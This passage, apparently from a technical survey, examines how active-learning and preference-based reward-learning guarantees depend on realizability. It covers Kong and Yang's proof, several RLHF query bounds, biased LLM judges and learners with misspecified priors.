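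The star number of the same class is only 2. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) attributes this gap to one difference in the definitions, which is that the eluder dimension compares an item only with those before it, while the star number compares it with all the others. The star number is therefore never larger than the eluder dimension and can be arbitrarily smaller. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* adds that, for yes-or-no rules, the eluder dimension is finite exactly when both the star number and the "threshold dimension" are finite. The threshold dimension measures the longest series of successive cuts that can be found inside the class.

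The large value for cuts reflects a real limit on learners that must choose all their questions in advance. Such a learner has to ask about all 1,000 flips, because the cuts just below and just above flip k differ only on flip k. Binary search needs fewer questions because it chooses each one using the earlier answers. Kong and Yang's method asks its questions in a batch and can't adapt this way, so it needs a class in which a few items determine the rest, as in the linear case.

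### Where the proof uses realizability

The proof has to show that the fitted function f̃ is close to the teacher's response function f* on every item in the pool, including those she never judged. It does this in two stages, and each depends on f* being in F.

The first stage concerns the chosen items. Write l(z) for the teacher's answer about z, which is 0 or 1. The algorithm picked f̃ because no function in F has a smaller sum of squared errors. Since f* is also in F,

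Σ (f̃(z) − l(z))² ≤ Σ (f*(z) − l(z))²

Kong and Yang use this inequality without comment, but it is the whole reason why the fit tracks the teacher. If f* were outside F, it could fit the answers better than any candidate, and the inequality could fail. Expanding the squares and cancelling gives

Σ (f̃(z) − f*(z))² ≤ 2 Σ (f̃(z) − f*(z)) · (l(z) − f*(z))

The left side is the squared distance between the fit and the truth. On the right, l(z) − f*(z) is the noise in one answer, which is zero on average. For any candidate fixed in advance, most of these terms cancel, and a standard inequality due to Hoeffding keeps the sum to roughly the distance itself times a slowly growing factor. Dividing both sides by the distance leaves

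‖f̃ − f*‖ ≤ β, where β is of the order √( log(1/δ) + dim(F) · log N )

The bound includes the dim(F) term because the algorithm chose f̃ after seeing the answers and may have fitted the noise. The bound must therefore hold for all candidates at once, and the Kolmogorov dimension measures how many essentially different ones there are. It also helps that the algorithm picks the items before it sees any answers, because the noise then cannot influence the choice.

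The second stage extends the result to the rest of the pool. Both f̃ and f* are in F, and they nearly agree on the chosen items. They are therefore one of the pairs over which the algorithm took the maximum when it computed the bonus, and so for every item z in the pool

|f̃(z) − f*(z)| ≤ b(z)

The learner can calculate the bonus b(z) from F and the pool without knowing f*. The bonus limits how much the candidates disagree with each other. Under realizability, it also limits their error about the person, but this second limit no longer holds if f* is outside F.

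The remaining step is to show that N questions make every bonus small. This step concerns only F, so it would hold for any teacher. Suppose the algorithm has chosen L items whose bonus exceeded some value t when it chose them. We can sort these items into groups by placing each in the first group on which it does not depend. No group can contain more items than the eluder dimension, so if L is large, some item must depend on many separate groups.

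But that item had a bonus above t, so two candidates differ by more than t there. By the definition of dependence, they must also be more than t apart on each of those groups. The two candidates nearly agree on all the earlier items, so the squared distances sum to at most β². This limits L to about (β²/t² + 1) times the eluder dimension.

Large bonuses are therefore rare. A bonus can't increase as the algorithm adds items, because each new item can only rule out pairs. After N rounds, the largest bonus in the pool is at most the average bonus of the items chosen, which is of the order β · √(dim(F) · log N / N). Since β² grows with dim(F), bringing the bonus below Δ/2 takes about dim²(F)/Δ² questions. One factor of dim(F) comes from the number of items whose answers the learner can't predict from earlier ones, and the other from the class's capacity to fit noise.

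The labels then follow from arithmetic. Suppose the margin is 0.3 and the teacher would approve a certain flip 85% of the time. The fitted function is within 0.15 of her probability, so it gives at least 0.70. Rounding may subtract another 0.15, which leaves 0.55. This is still above 1/2, so the label is correct. The rounding isn't needed to label the pool, since 0.70 is already above 1/2. Kong and Yang include it because it leaves only finitely many possible labellings, which simplifies their argument about situations outside the pool.

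The algorithm needs Δ as an input, but a designer usually doesn't know it. Kong and Yang suggest guessing 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, until the fitted function f̃ stays far enough from 1/2 on every item in the pool. This adds only a logarithmic factor. But the test is applied to f̃, not the teacher, so it too relies on the two being close, and hence on realizability.

### Why a stricter target needs no extra questions

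The final goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Kong and Yang call a policy ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Their bound on the number of questions does not contain ε, so requiring a smaller ε does not raise the bound.

The learner only needs to estimate the teacher's probabilities to within about Δ. At that precision all the labels in the pool are right, and greater precision would not change them. A stricter target requires more exploration, and the number of practice runs grows like 1/ε², but these runs happen in a simulator and take little effort. They make the pool larger without raising the bound on questions to the teacher, because a few well-chosen items determine the rest.

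Kong and Yang contrast this with standard reinforcement learning, which must query the reward function on the order of 1/ε² times. The comparison is fair, but the advantage depends heavily on the assumptions about the teacher. Hanneke and Yang also study noisy answers with a margin, but they assume only that the class contains the best classifier, not the teacher's response function. In their setting, the number of questions for linear boundaries in two or more dimensions must grow at least like 1/ε in the worst case.

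The two results are compatible because Kong and Yang's version of realizability requires more. In their linear class, the teacher's probability changes gradually with the weighted sum of features. If it stays at least 0.3 away from 1/2 on every item, no item can lie close to the boundary between good and bad. Under Hanneke and Yang's weaker condition, her probability may jump from 0.2 to 0.8 at the boundary, and items may lie arbitrarily close to it. The learner then has to locate the boundary more precisely as ε shrinks. A designer who assumes that the whole response function is linear rules out those difficult items.

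An appendix to Kong and Yang's paper replaces the margin with a weaker condition that allows some items on which the teacher is nearly undecided. Under any policy, the probability that the program meets an item where f* is within t of 1/2 must be less than c · t^α, where c and α are constants. A larger α makes such items rarer.

The same algorithm can then run with an artificial margin that shrinks as the program explores more, so that very few items in the pool fall inside it. The program may mislabel those few, but they hardly affect the policy. Now a stricter target does require more questions to the teacher, because a smaller ε requires more exploration, which requires a smaller artificial margin, which in turn requires more questions. The bound on the number of questions grows like (1/ε)^(4/α).

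The logistic teacher from the previous section is an example, if the learner uses the logistic class that contains her response function. With flips spread evenly over the range, the share of flips within t of a tie is roughly 2t, so α = 1 and the bound grows like 1/ε⁴. Halving the permitted loss then multiplies the bound by 16. For α = 1/2, the bound grows like 1/ε⁸.

These figures may be far too pessimistic. In Hanneke and Yang's classification problem, the number of questions under the condition that corresponds to α = 1/2 grows only like 1/ε^(4/3), up to logarithmic factors. Their ε is an excess error rate and not a loss of reward, so the exponents are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a better analysis could improve the bound a lot. In any case, a designer who relies on a fixed number of questions is relying on the margin as well as on realizability, even though near-ties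 seem normal in human judgment.

### The simulation

Kong and Yang tested their method in a small random environment with 20 states, where each run lasted two steps. The program had ten possible actions at the first step and three at the second. Each item had five features. The program explored for 2,000 steps before asking any questions, and the results were averaged over 100 trials.

With a margin of 0.05, the active method needed about 70 questions to find a 0.02-optimal policy, and the passive method needed about 200. The active method needed about 150 to find a 0.01-optimal policy. With the number of questions fixed at 100, the average loss was 0.05 at a margin of 0.02, 0.02 at a margin of 0.05, and 0.005 at a margin of 0.1. The loss fell as the margin grew, which is consistent with the theorem, but three values are too few to confirm the exact dependence on Δ.

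The theorem gives a number of questions that is enough to get every label right, and that number is the same for every ε. A program can find a fairly good policy well before asking that many, so the theorem is consistent with the result that the active method needed twice as many questions for the stricter target.

The environment is tiny. Every run starts in the same state, so the program can encounter at most 70 different items, ten at the first step and three in each of 20 states at the second. But the answers are very noisy. For an item at the margin, where the teacher answers correctly 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 answers to be right with 95% probability. A learner that treated each item separately could ask more questions about one such item than either method asked in the whole task. Both methods avoid this by pooling the answers to estimate a few weights.

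The simulated teacher's response function belongs to F by construction, so the active and passive methods benefit equally from realizability. The difference between 70 and 200 questions measures the value of choosing the items well when realizability holds.

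## How do guarantees for preference comparisons use the assumption?

Kong and Yang's proof concerns good-or-bad verdicts on single flips. In a comparison, each item is a pair of flips, and a pool of 1,000 flips contains 499,500 pairs, so the learner has far more to infer from a few answers. Designers usually build the class F from a set of candidate reward functions, each of which gives every flip a number, and a link, which is a fixed curve that converts the difference between two rewards into the probability of choosing one flip over the other.

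The most common link is the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first preferred to second) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two options. Suppose three flips have rewards of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. The first two rewards differ by 1.1, so the teacher prefers the first flip to the second about 75% of the time. The second and third also differ by 1.1, so the teacher prefers the second to the third equally often. The first and third differ by 2.2, so the teacher prefers the first about 90% of the time. The learner can therefore calculate this last probability from the other two, without asking the teacher to compare the first and third flips.

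The prediction depends on the link. Another common choice is the linear link, which converts a difference d into the probability (d + 1)/2. Under this link, a preference of 75% means a difference of 0.5, so the first and third flips differ by 1. The same two observations then lead to a prediction that the teacher prefers the first flip to the third 100% of the time, instead of 90%.

### A joint claim about rewards and choices

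For comparisons, realizability therefore requires both that the person's reward function is in the set and that she chooses between options according to the link. Either condition can fail without the other. Suppose a teacher ranks all flips by a consistent reward but carelessly picks the worse flip in one comparison out of five, however different the two are. If she ranks flip A above B and B above C, she picks A over B, B over C, and A over C 80% of the time each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply that she would pick A over C about 94% of the time. No reward function reproduces her answers through the logistic link, so she is outside the class even if the set contains every possible reward function.

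An error in the link is sometimes harmless. If a teacher is twice as sensitive to differences in reward as the link assumes, doubling all her rewards gives exactly her probabilities. But this works only if the set contains the doubled function, and many analyses restrict rewards to a fixed range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 1, and under the logistic link no preference probability can exceed about 73%. No function in the set can then match a teacher who prefers a clean landing to a crash 99% of the time.

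### Asking only when the best option is in doubt

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, use this range and link as an example, but their theorem is more general. In each round, their learner faces a situation with A possible options, such as a user's question and A candidate replies. It selects two options and decides whether to ask an expert which is better. Each candidate function gives every pair a strength between −1 and 1, which is positive if the first option is better, and a known link converts the strength into a probability. (They write f* for the expert's strength function, while here f* remains the probability.)

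Their version of realizability is that the expert's strength function is in the class. They also require every candidate to be antisymmetric, so that swapping the two options reverses the sign, and transitive, so that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Antisymmetry excludes an expert who favours whichever option comes first on the screen, and transitivity excludes one who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The careless teacher is not excluded, because her strength under the linear link is 0.6 whenever the better flip comes first, and the designer can include that function in the class. A known link excludes very few people by itself, since any probability within its range corresponds to some strength. It becomes restrictive when the strengths must be differences between rewards.

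The learner keeps a confidence set, which contains the candidates that have stayed close to its past predictions on the pairs it asked about. When a new situation arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the best option under each candidate in the confidence set.
2. If every candidate has the same best option, take that option without asking.
3. Otherwise, select two of the contested options at random, ask the expert to compare them, and update the predictions and the confidence set.

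(If its estimated losses grow too large, the learner begins to favour the options that look better in step 3.)

The number of questions depends on a gap, written Δ by Sekhari and colleagues, which is the smallest strength by which the best option beats any other option in any situation. Unlike Kong and Yang's noise margin, which keeps the probability away from 1/2 on every item, Δ concerns only comparisons with the best option, so two bad replies can be exactly tied. Δ is also measured on a different scale. Under the logistic link, a Δ of 0.4 means that the expert prefers the best option at least 60% of the time, which is only 0.1 above 1/2.

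Suppose the gap Δ is 0.2 and the learner asks a question. If the expert's strength function is still in the confidence set, some other candidate in the set must have a different best reply. Let a be the expert's best reply and b the other candidate's. The expert's strength for a against b is at least 0.2, while the other candidate's is zero or less, so the two functions differ by at least 0.2 on this pair. The learner thus asks only when candidates disagree by at least Δ, although it never has to know Δ. The eluder dimension limits how many pairs can produce disagreements this large.

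This argument fails if the expert's function leaves the confidence set. Sekhari and colleagues therefore state their bound assuming the function stays in the set in every round, and prove separately that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ. That second proof uses realizability in the same way as Kong and Yang's.

Without this condition, the remaining candidates could have different best options while differing by much less than Δ, and the learner might keep asking. They could also all have the same wrong option as their best. The learner would then take that option without asking, and since the confidence set only shrinks, it would never ask about that situation again. The second failure seems worse to me, because a designer would notice the extra questions in the first.

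Ignoring logarithms, the learner asks at most on the order of

A³ · dim²/Δ²

questions, where dim is the eluder dimension of the class of strength functions. It also never asks more than one question per round. Going from two options to ten multiplies the bound by 125. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, any learner with comparably small losses needs on the order of A/Δ² questions. The dependence on Δ therefore cannot be improved, but the dependence on A might be.

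Another version of the guarantee does not require the gap Δ. It replaces Δ with any threshold and adds a term that grows with the square of the number of rounds in which the best option leads by less than that threshold. This version is useful only if near-ties for first place are rare.

For tasks with several steps, the guarantees assume that the expert compares two actions by how much reward she would collect afterwards if she continued to follow her own policy. The learner can then outperform the expert, because she may recognise the better action without being able to choose it reliably herself. But realizability now also depends on what she has in mind when she answers. If she imagines how a perfect player would continue, her response function is different, and the class may not contain it.

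### Fewer questions for linear rewards

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the factor A³ by making stronger assumptions: each reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the link is known and never too flat. Their learner requests a comparison only if the features of the two options differ in a direction that earlier comparisons have not covered enough. The bound is on the order of d²/Δ² and does not depend on the number of options. Unlike Sekhari and colleagues' learner, theirs needs Δ in advance to set its threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if the designer doesn't know Δ.

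The lemma that bounds the number of questions depends only on the features and the threshold, so it holds whatever the person answers, even if their preferences fall outside the class. Realizability is needed to show that the learned weights are close to the person's and that the chosen options are good.

Ji and colleagues then adapted the idea to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model and uses the Bradley–Terry link. Their data set had about 62,000 prompts, each with two replies and a stored preference label. The active version, ADPO, looks up the label only when the model's own predicted rewards for the two replies are close. Otherwise it trains on the model's prediction as if that were the label. (The printed formula has this condition the wrong way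 round, but the text and the results fit this description.)

ADPO used about 32,000 labels, a saving of 48%. Ji and colleagues measured the result by the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
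| ADPO without the model's own labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

I don't think this is strong evidence that choosing the questions well helps. Ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the saving was available without any selection. When ADPO skipped the pairs it was confident about instead of labelling them itself, it did slightly worse than DPO stopped early and used more labels. Full ADPO's advantage also comes from one test, TruthfulQA, where it gained 3.6 points. Its average on the other five is about 0.3 points below DPO's. None of the six tests measures how well the model predicts people's preferences, and Ji and colleagues say their theory does not directly apply to ADPO.

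### Letting random reward models decide

Sekhari and colleagues' learner has to find the best option under every candidate in its confidence set, which can be very slow for a large class. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) replaces this search with random draws. The teacher compares two whole runs of a task, and the learner never sees a reward for a single step. The learner fits a reward function to the answers so far, then adds random noise to the function's weights to produce many slightly different reward functions. Each function gives a difference in reward between two runs. The learner asks the teacher to compare the runs only if this difference changes by more than a threshold ε, on average, between two randomly drawn functions.

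Wu and Sun assume that the reward of each step is a weighted sum of d known features, that the link is known, and that the same features describe how the environment moves from one state to the next. They need no gap, because the designer chooses ε. The number of questions is at most on the order of

d⁴(κ + B²)²/ε²

where B limits the size of the weights and κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the link. A larger threshold saves questions but leads to worse behaviour. Over 10,000 rounds, and ignoring all other factors, one setting gives about 100 questions and a total loss of about 1,000. Another gives a loss of about 100 but asks in every round. Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound shows that no method can achieve a better trade-off as the number of rounds grows.

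Admitting very consistent people into a Bradley–Terry class increases κ, which weakens the guarantee. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and a run has H steps, two runs can differ by up to H, and κ grows like e^H. It is about 5 for one step and about 22,000 for ten. The logistic curve is almost flat at large differences, so a teacher who nearly always prefers one run gives almost no information about how much better it is. The bound contains the square of κ, so it is useless as a budget for long runs unless the designer rescales the rewards. Rescaling them to a narrow range again limits how consistent the teacher may be.

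Wu and Sun also analyse a Bayesian learner that can use nonlinear rewards. Realizability then means that the person's reward function is drawn from the learner's prior distribution. This is a stronger assumption than the grain of truth discussed earlier, which only requires the prior to give the truth positive probability. The guarantee also holds only on average over reward functions drawn from the prior, so it may not hold for a particular person.

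### Concentrating on near-ties

A learner that only has to find the best reply can ignore the order of the others. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model should get this order right too, and require the correct label for every pair in a pool. They "consider a realizable setting", in which each pair's score is a weighted sum of d features and a known link function converts that score into a probability. They also assume that no score is zero, so even a tie between two bad replies would violate this assumption. The assumption is close to Kong and Yang's noise margin, but on a different scale.

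Many earlier methods ask about the pair whose score is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that this can waste questions. If the learner estimates one pair's score at 2 ± 1.5, the first reply is almost certainly better, and a more precise estimate would not change the label. If it estimates another pair's score at 0.1 ± 0.4, either reply could be better, even though the uncertainty is smaller. Their simple greedy method subtracts the absolute value of the estimate from the uncertainty and asks about the pair with the highest result. In this example it chooses the second pair, which gets 0.3, over the first, which gets −0.5.

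The paper illustrates the gain with d pairs whose answers give no information about each other. Every pair has a score of 1 except one, which has a small score ε. A method that reduces uncertainty everywhere needs on the order of d/ε² questions, while the greedy method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions compared with 200, up to constants and logarithms.

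A second algorithm has a guarantee that depends on the particular pool and person. It uses on the order of ρ* + κd² questions, ignoring logarithms, where κ is again one divided by the smallest slope of the link on the pool. For any division of the questions among the pairs, consider the largest ratio of an estimated score's variance to the square of the true score. The smallest value of this ratio that any division can achieve is ρ*. For the logistic link, Zhao and Jun prove that the ρ* term is close to the best possible if the scores are not too large.

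These guarantees assume that the interval around each estimated score contains the true score with high probability. If no function in the class describes the person's preferences, she has no true score of the required form, and the learner may settle on the wrong label for a pair and stop asking about it.

### False answers and missing rewards

The results so far treat every answer as a random draw whose probabilities come from a known link function. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the link function. They assume that a true answer always favours the run with the higher reward, and that some answers are false because of mistakes, misjudgment or sabotage. They need no information about which answers are false or why.

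A single false answer could permanently eliminate the person's own reward function, so Xie and colleagues' method collects answers in batches and assumes that at most a fixed share of each batch is false. If a batch has ten answers and the share is 20%, the method keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight of them. This includes the person's own reward function, because it agrees with all the true answers.

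The limit on the share of false answers must hold in every batch. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being false, a batch of ten contains more than two false answers about 32% of the time, and one such batch can eliminate the correct function. The designer therefore has to allow for a larger share than the average error rate, so each batch eliminates fewer candidates. Xie and colleagues' bound on the number of questions applies only when all answers are true.

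They tested their method on simulated robots, using a program that compared runs by a known reward and flipped some of the answers. In a walking task with 30% of the answers flipped, their method scored 417, while a standard method based on the Bradley–Terry model scored 277. With no answers flipped, the scores were 459 and 444.

This robust method replaces only the assumption about how the person chooses. Xie and colleagues still assume that the initial space of candidate reward functions contains hers. In their experiments, this space contains every setting of a neural network's weights, which they say guarantees that it includes her reward function. This holds only if a network of that size can represent her reward function from the inputs it receives. If she cares which way the robot faces and the inputs leave this out, her answers can all be true and still contradict every candidate.

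The method may also tolerate a small violation of the assumption. The argument that the correct function survives applies to any function that agrees with at least eight answers in every batch, even if it isn't the person's own. But the learner chooses pairs on which the candidates disagree, so the best candidate's errors could be much more common in these batches than among pairs in general.

The table gives the bounds up to constants and logarithms. They are not directly comparable, because the learners have different goals.

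| Result | Form of realizability | Other assumptions | Query bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sekhari and colleagues | The person's strength function is in the class, and the link is known | Antisymmetric and transitive candidates; a gap Δ between the best option and the rest | A³ · dim²/Δ² |
| Ji and colleagues | The reward is linear in d known features, and the link is known | A known gap Δ; a minimum slope of the link | d²/Δ² |
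| Wu and Sun, linear version | The reward is linear in d known features, and the link is known | Linear dynamics; a minimum slope of the link; a chosen threshold ε | d⁴(κ + B²)²/ε² |
| Wu and Sun, Bayesian version | Nature draws the reward and the dynamics from the learner's priors, and the link is known | A minimum slope of the link; classes of limited complexity; a chosen threshold ε | κ² · dim/ε², times the log-size of the reward class, on average over the priors |
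| Zhao and Jun | The score of each pair is linear in d known features, and the link is known | No score is zero; a known minimum slope of the link | ρ* + κd² |
| Xie and colleagues | The person's reward parameter is in the initial space, and true answers favour the higher reward | At most a known share of false answers per batch | Disagreement coefficient × VC dimension (a measure of the class's capacity) × log(1/error rate), only if all answers are true |

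## What goes wrong when the response function lies outside the class?

A learner with the wrong class may get no sign of it from the answers. Suppose again that it has 1,000 backflips sorted by height and assumes that the teacher approves every flip above some cutoff. In fact she dislikes very high flips as much as very low ones, and she approves only flips 301 to 700. (The examples with backflips below are original calculations, not results from the literature.)

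Binary search starts with flip 500, which she approves. Every cutoff rule that approves flip 500 also approves all the higher ones, so the learner never asks about them. It then asks about flips 250, 375, 312, 281, 296, 304, 300, 302 and 301, and concludes that she approves every flip from 301 upwards. All ten answers agree with this rule, but it mislabels the 300 flips above 700.

The final rule's agreement with every answer is not evidence that the class contains the teacher's response function, because binary search always ends with such a rule. The learner queries a flip only if some of the remaining rules approve it and others reject it, so at least one rule survives either answer. Even if the teacher answered at random, the learner would end with a rule that matched every answer.

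Asking about ten random flips would probably have shown that none of the learner's rules was correct. An approved flip below a rejected one contradicts every cutoff rule, and ten random flips include such a pair about 97% of the time. The contradiction alone would not have revealed the right labels.

Binary search found the best cutoff rule here, since no other makes fewer than 300 mistakes, but only by luck. If the teacher approves only flips 451 to 550, the same procedure returns the rule that approves everything from 451 upwards, which makes 450 mistakes. The rule that rejects every flip would make only 100.

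Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's procedure, which takes the flips in random order, fails in the same way. With the first teacher, the outcome depends on the first flip it reaches above number 300. If she approves that flip, which happens with probability 4/7, the learner stops asking about higher ones and ends with 300 mistakes. If she rejects it, the learner infers that she rejects everything lower too, and it ends up rejecting every flip, with 400 mistakes. The same consistent teacher can thus lead the learner to two different conclusions, each of which fits every answer it asked for in that run.

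### The mix of questions changes the conclusion

Learners that average over many noisy answers have a related problem. Suppose there are two types of flip. The teacher approves type A 90% of the time and type B 20% of the time, but the learner fits a single constant probability to all her answers. If a share p of the questions concerns type A, the constant settles at

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

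This crosses 1/2 when p is 3/7, or about 43%. The learner labels every flip good if the share of type A is larger than that, and bad if it is smaller.

Suppose 30% of the pool is of type A. With random questions, the learner fits a constant of 0.41, so it labels everything bad and is wrong about 30% of the pool. With a selection rule that picks both types equally often, it fits 0.55, so it labels everything good and is wrong about 70%. Further answers under this rule only concentrate its estimate around 0.55.

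If the class allowed a separate probability for each type, the estimates would approach 0.9 and 0.2 under any mix that included both. A lopsided mix would only slow the learner down. Collecting 100 answers about type A would take 1,000 questions if a tenth of them concerned type A, but 200 if half did. The choice of questions therefore affects the speed of learning whether or not realizability holds, but it affects the final estimates only when realizability fails.

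The effect can be mild. When the linear class was fitted to the logistic teacher, evenly spread questions gave a weight of about 0.844. Kong and Yang's algorithm queries only flips at the two ends, so its weight settles at about 0.762. The largest error stays at about 0.041 but moves from the ends to flips in between, and the fitted model still labels every flip correctly.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect when a language model compares replies in place of a person. The judge's preferences lie outside the class, while people's preferences are assumed to lie inside it, following a Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards. For a pair of replies z, the judge prefers the first with probability q(z) and people prefer it with probability p*(z). The difference is δ(z) = q(z) − p*(z).

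Whether these errors distort the learned reward depends on the average of δ(z)·X(z), where X(z) is the difference between the features of the two replies. Call this average b. Under some reference mix of pairs ν it may be zero, because the errors cancel. Active selection replaces ν with another mix ξ, and then

b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω(Z) − 1) · δ(Z) · X(Z)]

where ω(z) is the factor by which selection makes the pair z more common. Even if b_ν is zero, the second term usually isn't.

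For example, suppose length is the only feature and the first reply in every pair is longer by the same amount. People prefer the longer reply 45% of the time. The judge picks it 55% of the time on programming questions and 35% of the time on all others. With equal numbers of both, the judge picks the longer reply 45% of the time overall, and the learned reward is correctly higher for short replies. If 80% of the selected pairs concern programming, the overall rate rises to 51% and the learned reward is higher for long replies.

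Calibrating the judge beforehand doesn't remove the danger. Calibration means that, among pairs where the judge's probability for the first reply is, say, 70%, people prefer that reply 70% of the time. Du, Zhang and colleagues point out that calibration holds for the reference mix of pairs but can fail for the selected mix.

Their remedy is to estimate the judge's deviations together with the human reward, using a small set of trusted human labels, and to select pairs that help tell the two apart. Their theory assumes that the judge's deviation is linear in known features on the log-odds scale, so it still relies on a realizability assumption, now about the judge. In a simulation where they learned those features from too little data, a simpler selection rule did better than theirs.

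They also tested the method on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies, with 17 different judges. They measured the loss against a reward fitted to separate human data:

| Selection of pairs for the judge | Loss (in thousandths) | Correct predictions of human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
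| Du, Zhang and colleagues' method | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Querying the most uncertain pairs led to worse performance than making no queries. This would be expected if selection had exposed the judges' errors, but it doesn't prove that it did. A baseline that used only human labels did even worse, with a loss of 18.25, so noise from small samples may explain part of the result. The gains in predicting human choices are also tiny with every method.

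### Certainty about the wrong candidate

A Bayesian learner usually becomes certain even when none of its candidates is right. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the learner's belief eventually concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, usually just one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for classes that no finite list of parameters can describe.

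The closest candidate in this sense can give the wrong label. Suppose the teacher approves flips 55% of the time, and the learner considers two approval probabilities, 0.95 and 0.3, equally likely at the start. Only the first gives the right label. After 20 typical answers, 11 yes and 9 no, the odds are about 64,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3, so the learner is almost certain that the teacher usually rejects flips. This happens because the divergence penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the 0.95 candidate gives each of the nine rejections only a 5% chance.

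Berk also found that the belief need not converge when several candidates are equally close. For example, suppose a teacher says yes half the time and the candidates are 0.3 and 0.7. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each no divides them by the same factor, so the odds depend only on the surplus of one answer over the other. A surplus of ten is ordinary after 100 answers, and it produces odds of almost 5,000 to 1. But the surplus keeps fluctuating and repeatedly changes sign, so the learner will at some point be just as confident of the other candidate.

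Non-Bayesian learners can be overconfident too. The curve of the stricter teacher described earlier crosses 1/2 at x = 0.3, but every line in the class crosses 1/2 at x = 0. Because the lines agree there, Kong and Yang's bonus, their measure of uncertainty, is zero at that point from the start, although every line is off by about 0.15. Elsewhere the bonus shrinks as answers come in. With enough answers, the algorithm learns a positive weight and the bonus is close to zero everywhere. It still mislabels every flip between 0 and 0.3, which is 15% of the flips if they are evenly spread.

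### A learner that never settles

Berk's learner has no influence on its data, whereas an active learner chooses its questions based on what it believes. A wrong belief can therefore determine the evidence that later confirms or undermines it.

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, analyse a Bayesian who considers two theories, both false. Their main example is a seller who doesn't know how her customers react to prices. Under theory 1 they hardly react, so a high price is best. Under theory 0 they react strongly, so a low price is best. In fact customers hardly react when prices are low and react strongly when prices are high. The seller can charge a low, a middle or a high price, and observes her profit with random noise. Fudenberg and colleagues normalise the profits for easier algebra, which is why some are negative:

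| Price | Profit under theory 1 | Profit under theory 0 | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

If the seller is nearly sure of theory 1, she charges the high price and expects a profit of 1. Her actual profit averages −1.3, which is closer to theory 0's prediction of −3 (1.7 away) than to theory 1's prediction (2.3 away), so her belief moves towards theory 0. Once she is nearly sure of theory 0, she charges the low price, and by symmetry her belief moves back towards theory 1.

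The middle price can stop this cycle. Both theories predict the same profit at that price, so the seller learns nothing from charging it. A seller who cares only about current profit charges it whenever she gives theory 1 a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Once her belief enters that range, it stays fixed and she never changes the price again.

A seller who is patient enough, with a discount rate below 6/σ² (where σ is the size of the noise in her profits), never charges the middle price. She expects that learning which theory is true will raise her later profits, so she keeps experimenting, and her beliefs and prices never settle.

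The middle price is the best of the three, so the seller earns more by being impatient. Patience helps only if the class contains the true response function. In that case, Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient enough learner ends up with the best action, provided the actions that are best under each theory are informative, whereas an impatient one may stop experimenting too early.

The patient seller also has no compelling reason to doubt her theories. Profits are noisy, so any sequence of profits is possible under either theory, and a strict Bayesian never has to reject both.

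Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when a learner considers two theories, its beliefs can converge in only two ways. The learner may reach a belief at which an uninformative action looks best, or it may approach certainty about one theory while the action that looks best under that theory produces evidence for it. Beliefs converge, however patient the learner is, if one theory is closer to the truth than the other for every action.

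Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, later showed that only "uniform Berk–Nash equilibria" can be long-run outcomes. In an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner's action is best given its belief, and its belief is the one that best fits the data that action generates. The uniform version is stricter, but neither requires the belief to be close to the truth about actions the learner doesn't take.

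These results are about prices, but a learner has the same structure if it uses a person's earlier answers to choose both its next question and its behaviour. Kong and Yang's algorithm can't get into such a cycle because it fixes all its questions before the first answer. Its fit settles, but on a function that depends on which questions it chose.

### How much a small error costs

In the cases so far, the class has mostly been badly wrong. A designer may reasonably hope that a slightly wrong class does only slight damage. We can check this by repeating Kong and Yang's proof without assuming realizability. The derivation is original but combines standard steps.

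Let g be the member of F closest to the person's response function, so that g and f* differ by at most ζ on every item. The original proof began with the fact that the fitted function f̃ has no larger squared error on the answers l(z) than f*. This may now be false, but it remains true of g, which is in F:

Σ (f̃(z) − l(z))² ≤ Σ (g(z) − l(z))²

Expanding the squares as before gives

Σ (f̃ − g)² ≤ 2 Σ (f̃ − g)(l − f*) + 2 Σ (f̃ − g)(f* − g)

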